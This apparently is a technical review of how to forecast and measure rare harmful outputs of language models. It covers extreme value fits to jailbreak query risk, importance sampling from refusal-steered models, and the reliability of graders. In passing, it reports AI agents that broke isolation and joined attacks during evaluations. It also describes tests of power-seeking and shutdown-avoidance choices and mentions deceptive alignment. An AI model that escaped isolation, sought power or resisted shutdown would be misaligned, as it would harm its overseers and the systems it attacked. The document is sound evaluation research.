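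Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that found this problem in conventional software. Programmers produced 27 versions of the same program, and the experimenters ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say this happens because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are harder for everyone.

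Independence is also hard to establish by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with two failing together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, even though joint failures would be about a thousand times more common than if the versions were independent.

In two cases from 2026, AI agents failed together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents, covering seven runs, in which its models broke into real systems during tests from a single evaluation partner. A misconfiguration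 had left the tests connected to the internet.

Neither 700 nor seven is a count of independent failures. Dividing either number by the total number of runs gives an average, but that average does not predict how many agents will be involved the next time isolation fails.

### How bad, as well as how often

A test without failures contains no harmful events, so it provides no evidence about how severe one would be. It can put an upper bound on the average harm per use only if severity also has an upper bound. If 1,000 test runs produce no failures and the worst possible harm is M, the average harm per use is at most about 0.003·M with 95% confidence, which is still large if M is a catastrophe.

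Minor failures are easier to study because they are more common. According to Kalra and Paddock, Americans had 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries for every 1.09 deaths. A few million miles of driving can therefore provide useful evidence about crashes and injuries, but not about deaths. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. An analysis of that record suggested that they might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but it could not compare injuries or deaths. Forecasting deaths from the number of crashes requires assuming a ratio between the two, and the ratio for human drivers may not apply to software, which may crash in different ways.

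Average severity is hard to measure when severity has a heavy tail. Suppose the smallest harm has size 1, and the probability that a harmful event is larger than x is x^(−a). A lower a means a heavier tail. The average severity is a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The table compares two values of a, assuming a tester has recorded 1,000 harmful events.

| | a = 3 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
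| Average severity | 1.5 | 11 |
| Typical size of the largest of 1,000 events | 10 | about 530 |
| Share of average severity from events larger than that | 1% | 53% |
| Average severity of the worst 1% of events | 7 | about 720 |

With a = 3, the 1,000 events give a good estimate of the average. With a = 1.1, more than half of the average comes from events larger than any the tester is likely to have recorded. So most testers would underestimate the average, and a few who happened to record an enormous event would overestimate it.

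The last row of the table is an expected shortfall, a measure that banks and insurers use for rare large losses. If X is the loss and v is the level that it exceeds with probability 1%, then

expected shortfall = average of X, given that X is above v

If the calculation uses the total harm from a deployment instead of the severity of one event, it distinguishes cases that have the same average. In the earlier example, independent failures and the possible flaw both averaged one failure per million uses. The worst 1% of deployments average about 4.4 failures if the failures are independent and 100 if they come from the flaw.

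Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than the average because it depends only on the worst cases. Of 1,000 recorded events, just ten are in the worst 1%, and with a heavy tail the largest of them can account for most of the estimate. A test without failures records no events, so any figure for expected shortfall has to come from assumptions about how severe failures would be and whether they share causes.

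## Can the riskiest queries in a small test forecast those in a large deployment?

Testers can learn more about a deployment from a test without failures if they also measure how close each query came to causing one. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these measurements to forecast how risky the worst query would be in deployments up to 900 times larger than the test. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by much more. Later work found that the method can fail badly on real prompts, especially if the test happens to omit a rare and dangerous kind of query.

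### More than pass or fail

If two models each refuse 1,000 dangerous requests, the rule of three gives them the same upper limit on the rate of harmful answers. But the first model's riskiest request might get a harmful answer once in a billion attempts, while the second model's might get one once in 500. Elicitation probabilities show this difference, just as token probabilities can show progress in small models that get every question wrong.

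Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast two new quantities, as well as aggregate risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries in a deployment. If the queries are jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), this risk measures how well the most effective one works. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold τ, such as 0.5, so it counts only queries that produce the behaviour fairly reliably.

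All three depend mainly on the few riskiest queries. Let Q_p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Q_p(1,000), but a forecast for 100,000 queries requires Q_p(100,000), which is higher than any elicitation probability in the test.

### A straight line through the highest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare extremes. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. As *Forecasting extreme outcomes* explains, if the distribution of this maximum settles down as n grows, it must settle into one particular family. (The maximum first has to be shifted and rescaled to keep it from growing with n.) The family has three types:

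| Type | How the tail behaves | Tail index ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Thins out roughly exponentially | 0 |
| Fréchet | Thins out as a power law, so extremes are larger | Above 0 |
| Weibull | Ends at a fixed upper limit | Below 0 |

Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, after converting each elicitation probability p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

where the logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and can take any value, so a forecast of ψ always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Their reason for expecting a Gumbel tail is an analogy with scaling laws. Picking the riskiest of n queries is a kind of optimisation, and −log p is the loss on the harmful output, so it might fall as a power law in n, much as a model's loss falls with training. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

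With a Gumbel tail, the share S of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially at high scores, so its logarithm is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

The tester estimates S from ranks. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should score above the highest result and about one in 100 above the tenth highest. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten highest scores gives a and b. If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S(Q) = 1/n, and

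log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a

The equation printed in the paper has the wrong sign for b. Converting the score back to a probability gives

−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

which is a power law in the number of queries. Since a is negative, −log p shrinks as n grows, and the top query's probability rises.

For example, suppose −log p for the top query shrinks by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. This corresponds to a = −8.0 and b = −22.4.

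| Queries | −log p of the top query | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 0.054 |

A tester who ran 1,000 queries would have seen none with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the behaviour, but in a deployment of a million queries, the riskiest would produce it about once in 18 attempts. The same line also gives the behaviour frequency. The top query reaches a threshold of p = 0.1 when n is about 6.6 million, so the forecast is that one query in 6.6 million has an elicitation probability above 0.1.

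### Nineteen substances

The main experiments covered requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and Jones and colleagues removed any query that contained a key word from the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They split the queries into tests (100 to 1,000 queries) and simulated deployments (10,000 to 90,000), so they could check each forecast against the maximum measured in the deployment.

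Measuring how often a model gives useful instructions takes many samples per query, so most of the experiments used proxies that need less compute. One was the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. Another was the probability of the key word in that sentence given the words before it, which measures the risk from an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the key word anywhere.

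The fixed sentence is only one of many ways a model can give the same information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) criticise relying on such handwritten proxies and propose measuring the probability of any harmful answer instead, with a method that needs far fewer samples.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues used a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test. The maximum of normally distributed scores also tends to the Gumbel type, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of fitting all the queries or only the riskiest, rather than the effect of the type of tail.

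| Misuse forecast | Error, ten highest scores | Error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Each figure is an average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, and 2.4 to about 250. Larger tests helped mainly the method that used the highest scores. Averaged across deployment sizes, its error for worst-query risk fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's fell only from 2.4 to 2.3. The ten highest scores are the top hundredth of a 1,000-query test, but the top tenth of a 100-query test, which is not very extreme.

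The baseline does much worse on behaviour frequency because small errors in the top probability become large errors in frequency. In the worked example, raising the top query's probability from 0.054 to 0.1 requires 6.6 times as many queries, so a baseline that moderately underestimates the probabilities of the riskiest queries will greatly underestimate how common those queries are.

Averaging the forecasts of behaviour frequency from many random test sets halved the error, from 0.80 to 0.38. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore came from which queries happened to be in the test. A developer with only one test set can't reduce the error this way. Averaging barely reduced the baseline's error, from 3.7 to 3.5, because its forecasts were nearly all wrong in the same direction.

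### 72% or 86%?

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. The paper's introduction and the summary that Jones and colleagues published on Anthropic's website give a higher figure, 86%, which covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The 72% covers every combination of sizes, including tests of only 100 queries. The 86% also comes from fewer forecasts, because a set of 100,000 queries can supply only one sample of 90,000.

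If 72% of forecasts missed by at most one power of ten and the average miss was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three on average. The absolute errors were still below 0.02 because nearly all the probabilities were tiny. Confusing one in a billion with one in a million hardly matters to a developer who wants to know whether any query will work half the time, but it matters a great deal for estimating the total risk over a billion queries.

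The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would be too low half the time, but for this forecast the figure should be about 63%. Even if Q_p(n) were known exactly, the chance that none of n queries would exceed it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, so the true maximum would be above the forecast the other 63% of the time. The method therefore leans further towards overestimates than the comparison with 50% suggests. Overestimating is better for safety, but developers can't rely on it as a safety margin because large errors can still be underestimates.

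Some error is unavoidable because the maximum varies randomly between deployments. In the worked example, even if the line were known exactly, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a probability between about 0.012 and 0.069 in nine out of ten deployments.

### Whole answers and misaligned choices

The smaller experiment with whole answers used Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 queries per substance, with 100 or 500 sampled answers to each query. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the deployment's maximum would equal the test's. The forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of the cases where the maximum was below 0.5 in the test and above 0.5 in the deployment.

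These results are more relevant to real misuse than those for a fixed sentence, but they are also easier to achieve because the probabilities were larger and the deployments had at most 10,000 queries. Sampling noise also inflates the highest estimates. If 1,000 queries each had a true probability of 0.02 and the tester sampled 100 answers to each, the highest estimate would typically be about 0.08. The measured deployment maximum has the same bias as the scores used to make the forecast, so comparing the forecast with that maximum can't reveal the bias.

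Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They had Claude write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here a "query" is a system prompt combined with a question, and its elicitation probability is the chance the model picks the misaligned option.

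The forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Their advantage was much smaller on questions where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above 0.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. On those questions, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

They also combined ten questions at a time into one score for each system prompt, using the mean, the geometric mean or the lowest probability. The forecasts of the highest combined scores had an average error of 0.07, slightly worse than for single questions and no better than the baseline's 0.06. Combining results did not make the extremes easier to forecast here, and the forecaster still had to predict the highest score among 90,000 system prompts from a few hundred.

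A last experiment used the forecasts to choose how a tester should spend a fixed budget to find the single most effective attack. The tester could generate many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the rate for the forecasts rose to 79%.

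### How much ten points can tell

The method gives a single forecast with no error bars, even though it uses only ten points. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, the estimate of how fast the scores rise has a standard error of about a third of its value. Suppose the tester in the worked example has the right value at 1,000 queries but misjudges that rate by a third. The forecast for a million queries would be 0.02 or 0.11 instead of 0.054, and the forecast for a billion would be 0.11 or 0.50 instead of 0.29.

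The type of tail matters even more. In the table, only the tail index changes, while the top score and the local slope at 1,000 queries stay the same.

| Tail index ξ | Top query's probability at a million queries |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.013 |
| 0 (the straight line) | 0.054 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 |

Ten points are too few to distinguish these cases. The standard formula used in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the estimated index a standard error of about 0.3 with ten points, though the formula is reliable only for much larger samples. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index between two models takes about 1,570 extreme points from each.

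Zhou also shows that a small test can produce a convincing false result. In a pilot study of toxic text, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. Each estimate used 100 extreme points, and both fits passed a standard test. With 15 times as many prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference almost disappeared.

Even those later values were misleading, because the toxicity scores can't exceed 1 and some pile up near that limit. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the index was between −0.18 and 0 for all four models tested. This somewhat supports the assumption of a nearly Gumbel tail on a suitable scale. But the scores measure how toxic each output was, not the probability that a query produces a behaviour, and the interval for two of the models lay entirely below zero.

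Jones and colleagues validated forecasts up to nearly three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. They argue that a forecast for billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on logarithmic axes. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, about twice the longest distance they checked. Any curvature therefore has about twice the distance to build up, even though the line looks only a little longer on the graph.

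### A rare kind of query

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports the most detailed independent test and divides the forecast's error into parts with different causes.

The first problem is noise in the ranks. The method assumes that one query in m + 1 would exceed the highest of m scores. On a logarithmic scale, the true fraction is on average smaller, so the line rises too steeply and the forecast tends to be too high. This helps explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Assigning ranks differently can remove the bias but not the noise.

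The second is curvature. The true scores rise above the line if the tail is heavier than exponential and fall below it if the tail is lighter.

The third arises when the test misses a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual attack that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 is almost certain to contain some. If the other queries follow the worked example, the forecast for that deployment will be about 0.02, but the true worst-query risk will be at least 0.5. This can happen even when the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and the line fits the test perfectly. Fitting a different curve would not help, because the scores of ordinary queries contain no information about the unusual ones.

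Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such errors in 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection. Their risk score came from the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

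The comparison puts the method at a disadvantage in two ways. The factors come from the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst. The tests also had only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores were almost a quarter of the data. The smallest test that Jones and colleagues used was more than twice that size, and they found that the method does worse with small tests.

A further experiment suggests that the direction of the error depends on the size of the test. Using a similar score and one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts for deployments ten times larger than the test. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. Four of the five kinds of score they tried, including response length and toxicity, gave overestimates with 5,000 prompts. One possible reason is that these scores approach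 an upper limit, so the true curve flattens while the forecast line keeps rising, but their checks did not confirm this. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed margin.

Their own remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores fall closer to the line, instead of changing the forecasting method. In an artificial game where a model had to guard a password, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold, while training directly to lower the risk reduced it less than sixfold.

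Training was harder on real prompts from WildChat, where the first runs left the models producing mostly asterisks instead of usable replies. A gentler version of the training left the model answering normally and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs risk scores for as many queries as a deployment would contain, so it is less useful to a developer who wants a forecast because such a large test is too expensive. It could still help someone who has to make many forecasts from small tests. Training on a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy, since the model may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

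### Which queries will people send?

A forecast of this kind depends on both the model and the source of its queries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* for two behaviours, excessively long answers and endless repetition. They generated prompts from several artificial distributions and found that the probability of a given behaviour in the same model varied substantially from one distribution to another. They present their results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often these behaviours will occur in use.

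The queries that Jones and colleagues used were also artificial, written by a language model following one set of instructions. They probably resemble one another more than real users' queries do, so a deployment would be less likely to contain a rare kind of query missing from the test. This may partly explain why the method did better on them than on WildChat.

Small changes in wording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues often found shifts this large when they had a language model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to raise that probability. For one question, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most effective rewording. A test that includes each question in only one wording can therefore miss most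 of the risk.

Angell and colleagues also forecast worst-query risk without fitting a line. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They estimated F from 30% of the reworded questions, and the formula closely matched the results for the other 70%. This supports the use of measured probabilities, but it is a much easier test than the earlier ones because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and rewordings of the same question could appear in both. For any τ above the highest probability used to estimate F, the estimated F is 1, so the formula predicts zero risk. Forecasting the risk above that point requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line.

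Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and did not test what happens if this is false. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still have very different extremes. It is enough for two deployment queries in every n to come from a new and much riskier group. A group that small barely affects the average over all queries but can determine the maximum.

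The developer can partly guard against this problem if it can put an upper bound on how much more common high-scoring queries are in the deployment than in the test. Suppose queries above any high score are at most ten times as common in the deployment. Forecasting for ten times the expected number of queries then allows for the difference, although all the other errors remain. The bound is hard to justify, because attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

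Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. This would bring the test queries closer to those the model receives in deployment and show whether the highest scores still followed the line. However, a new kind of attack would appear in the data only after someone had used it.

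## How can the probability of a rare output be measured with few samples?

Forecasts of the riskiest query in a deployment start from measured elicitation probabilities, and low probabilities take many samples to measure. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, estimating that rate to within about 30% takes more than 100,000 samples, and a test may include thousands of queries. Researchers can reduce this number by sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the alteration. On small open models, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimate can still miss kinds of harm that the altered model rarely produces, and its accuracy depends on how well the grader identifies harmful answers.

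### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A behaviour may be rare because few queries trigger it, or because the queries that can trigger it do so in only a few of their samples. Suppose the overall rate, which is the average elicitation probability over all queries, is one in 10,000. If one query in 10,000 always produces the behaviour and the rest never do, sampling a typical query will never show it. If every query produces it once in 10,000 samples, 100,000 samples of any one query would show it about ten times.

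With greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next token, so each query has only one answer, and an output is rare only if few queries produce it. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one if it is repeated.

### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. For a fixed query, let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Summing over all possible answers,

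elicitation probability = Σ P(x)·h(x) = Σ Q(x)·[P(x)/Q(x)]·h(x)

The tester samples answers from the altered model, gives each harmful one the weight P(x)/Q(x), and divides the total weight by the number of samples. The weight is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model, so it corrects for how much more often the altered model produces that answer.

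Suppose the original model's true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000 and the altered model's rate is 1 in 100. In 500 samples, the original model would produce 0.05 harmful answers on average, so the tester would usually see none. The altered model would produce about five. If each has a weight of 0.01, the estimate of the original model's rate is 5 × 0.01/500, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.3 in 10,000, but matching that precision by sampling from the original model would take about 50,000 samples.

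The weights are rarely this even. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are plain instructions, which the altered model gives once in 100 samples, and half are instructions hidden in a story, which it gives once in 100,000. With 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that no harmful story appears, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate. If a story does appear, it has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, which is a hundred times too high. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs it only once.

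Angell and colleagues altered their models by steering, which means changing a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while it writes. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusal, and removing part of it from the activations makes the model refuse less. Steering requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

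Small differences between the two models multiply over a long answer. If the original model gives each token 5% less probability than the steered model does, a 200-token answer has a weight of 0.95^200, or about 0.00004. If it gives each token 5% more, the weight is about 17,000. To limit this, the researchers mixed the two models' probabilities at each token and could switch back to the original model partway through an answer. Tokens after the switch don't affect the weight. With a switch after 20 tokens, the same 5% differences give weights of 0.36 and 2.7. The researchers chose the strength of the steering, the mixture and the switching point using a tenth of the queries, then used the same settings for all queries.

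### Ask 10,000 times

The queries were 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, from a benchmark introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). On five open models, estimates from 1,000 steered samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues also asked two of the models 20 leading questions to test for flattery and 20 to test for made-up facts, and estimated how often each behaviour occurred. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour, flattery.

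The comparison can't check the lowest estimates. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples. A single harmful answer would make the ordinary estimate ten times too high. Without one, the estimate would be zero, and the researchers left queries with zero estimates out of the comparison. For one query they report a probability of five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm in practice by ordinary sampling.

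Their most striking result needed no importance sampling. They compared one greedy answer per query with 10,000 random samples per query.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

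For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of queries rose from 5 to about 230. A test with few samples can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after about 1,000 samples per query.

### How much of the rise could be grader error?

Rare grader mistakes can make a safe query appear unsafe after enough samples, just as they can make an impossible problem appear solved. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless answers, with each error independent, 9.5% of completely safe queries would appear unsafe after 10,000 samples. A false-alarm rate of about 1 in 7,400 would by itself produce the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

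The grader is a small language model, Gemma 2B, which Souly and colleagues fine-tuned on about 15,000 responses that a larger model had scored. They compared its scores with the median scores of five people on 1,361 responses from four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores were 0.023 too low on average, with a typical error of 0.084. It ranked 17 jailbreak methods in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

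That is good evidence that the grader can compare jailbreaks, but 1,361 responses are far too few to measure such a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.22%, about 16 times the 1 in 7,400 needed to explain the 74%. Ruling out that lower rate would take about 22,000 harmless answers without a false alarm. Angell and colleagues report no validation of their own and list grader errors as a limitation. They count a response as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more. One of their examples, which scored exactly 0.75, warns that making fake passports is illegal, then gives general information about how people do it. Whether such an answer is harmful depends on how much detail follows.

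Even the best graders make mistakes on ambiguous answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human labels on two datasets. A rubric-based version of StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5% and 93.0% of responses. The most accurate grader, JADES, still wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks. These rates would be much lower for plain refusals, which are easy to recognise and which one of the datasets left out. But if one answer in 1,000 is ambiguous and the grader wrongly flags 4% of those, about a third of safe queries would appear unsafe after 10,000 samples each.

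Other results suggest that false alarms don't explain most of the rise. A constant false-alarm rate of 1 in 7,400 would flag only 1.3% of queries after 100 samples, but Llama-3.1-8B had given a flagged answer to 11% of a 100-query subset by then. If false alarms were equally common for every model, Olmo's result would mean that they account for at most 17.9 of Llama's 74 points. Neither argument is conclusive, because some queries and some models may produce more ambiguous answers than others. People could check by reading the flagged answers, starting with one for each of the roughly 230 queries. The agreement between steered and ordinary sampling doesn't rule out false alarms, since both relied on the same grader.

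### Rewordings and unseen queries

Estimates that need fewer samples made it practical to compare rewordings of the same request, which can differ greatly in risk. Testing the 7,725 rewordings with 500 samples each requires about 3.9 million answers per model, compared with 77 million at 10,000 samples each.

To check the estimates, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary samples for the original wording of 100 of the requests and another 100 for each request's rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was higher with the rewordings, rising from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These samples came from the unaltered models, so they are direct evidence that importance sampling had found riskier wordings.

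The accurate forecasts of worst-query risk for unseen rewordings relied on the same estimates. Like sampling noise, errors in importance sampling can inflate both the forecast and the results used to check it. If each estimate had a 0.5% chance of being a hundred times too high, as in the example of the harmful stories, about 39 of the 7,725 wordings would have estimates inflated that much, and many of these would rank among the riskiest. The check with ordinary samples suggests that such inflated estimates were not common there.

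The tests covered single questions to models that answer without reasoning first. For a reasoning model, the weight must include every token of the reasoning and the answer, and for a conversation, every turn. The weights are therefore likely to become more uneven in these settings, where models do their longest and most consequential work.

### Extrapolating from the altered model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, use an altered model without weighting its answers. They blend the two models' logits, the scores that softmax turns into token probabilities:

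blended logits = λ · original logits + (1 − λ) · altered logits

The blend is the altered model at λ = 0 and the original at λ = 1. They measure how often it complies with a harmful request at several values of λ where compliance is common enough to count. Below a rate of about 50%, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly linearly as λ rose, so they extend the line to λ = 1. For example, if the blend complies 10% of the time at λ = 0.6 and 1% at λ = 0.7, the forecast for the original model is 1 in 100,000.

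Such a forecast can be very sensitive to noise. With 100 samples at each value of λ, a rate of 1% means one harmful answer. A second harmful answer at λ = 0.7 would raise the forecast sixteenfold, to about 1 in 6,300. The real fits use more closely spaced points, which reduces this sensitivity.

They tested whether the method could identify which requests Qwen3-4B would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, among requests it had refused 100 times out of 100. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many samples. This shows that it can rank requests by risk, but not that its probabilities are accurate. It also beat importance sampling, but the version tested used whole answers from the fully altered model, without the mixing and switching that keep the weights under control.

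A reader's comment on the work gives a simple case in which the extrapolation fails. Suppose a model calls its user a numbskull once in a million answers and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the altered version often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Blending in more of the altered model makes only "numbskull" more common. Extrapolating the line therefore gives a forecast of one insult in a million, when the true rate is eleven in a million. No theory supports the straight line, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

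### When few inputs trigger the behaviour

An altered model makes rare outputs common for a given query, but a tester still has to choose the query. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains an unusual trigger, sampling more answers to ordinary queries won't reveal the misbehaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, studies this problem partly because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents estimating the probability of rare outputs as a possible way to reduce such worst-case behaviour.

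In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of a rare output. In their test, a small model reads a sequence of random tokens from a specified distribution and outputs the most probable next token. Each method estimates the probability that this output is a particular target token, which is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion for the targets they used. Wu and Hilton approximated the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion sequences, and they limited the estimation methods to far less computation.

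One method, importance sampling over inputs, searches for sequences that make the target token more likely, then weights each by how likely it was to occur naturally. The search is difficult in text because tokens can't be changed gradually. For the rarest targets, it often finds no sequence that produces the target, so the estimate is exactly zero.

Wu and Hilton's alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works with the final activations, from which the model calculates the logits. It rescales the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It combines every such part with every remainder, so 65,536 activations produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and it estimates how many of these would make the model output the target.

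Combining the parts freely assumes they are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, x and x² have zero correlation even though x determines x². In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that QLD tends to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest targets.

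### Reaching a rare event in steps

Parulekar and Liu propose multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. Let s be the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The model outputs the target when s reaches zero. With rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 given the level before)

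The method starts with 2,000 activations and sets the first level so that 40% of them pass. It replaces the rest with copies of those that passed, then moves every copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. It then sets a higher level and repeats. Each level multiplies the estimated probability by 0.4, so about 23 levels reach one in a billion (0.4^23 is about 0.7 billionths). Each factor is easy to estimate because it is a share of 2,000 activations.

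Repeated runs for the same token gave almost the same result, so little of the error is random. Most of it comes from an assumption about which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu express this assumption in the random steps with Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. On the hardest type of input, 8% of the estimates with their chosen setting were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 92% with a normal distribution. These percentages come from only 12 tokens, but the difference is so large that there is little doubt the tails matter. The steps can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

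### Too high or too low?

To compare methods, researchers need a loss that measures how bad each error is. Wu and Hilton mainly used one that becomes infinite when an estimate is zero. They avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true values, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu instead use a loss that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

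q^(a−2) · ∫ (t − q)·(t + ε)^(−a) dt, from t = q to t = p

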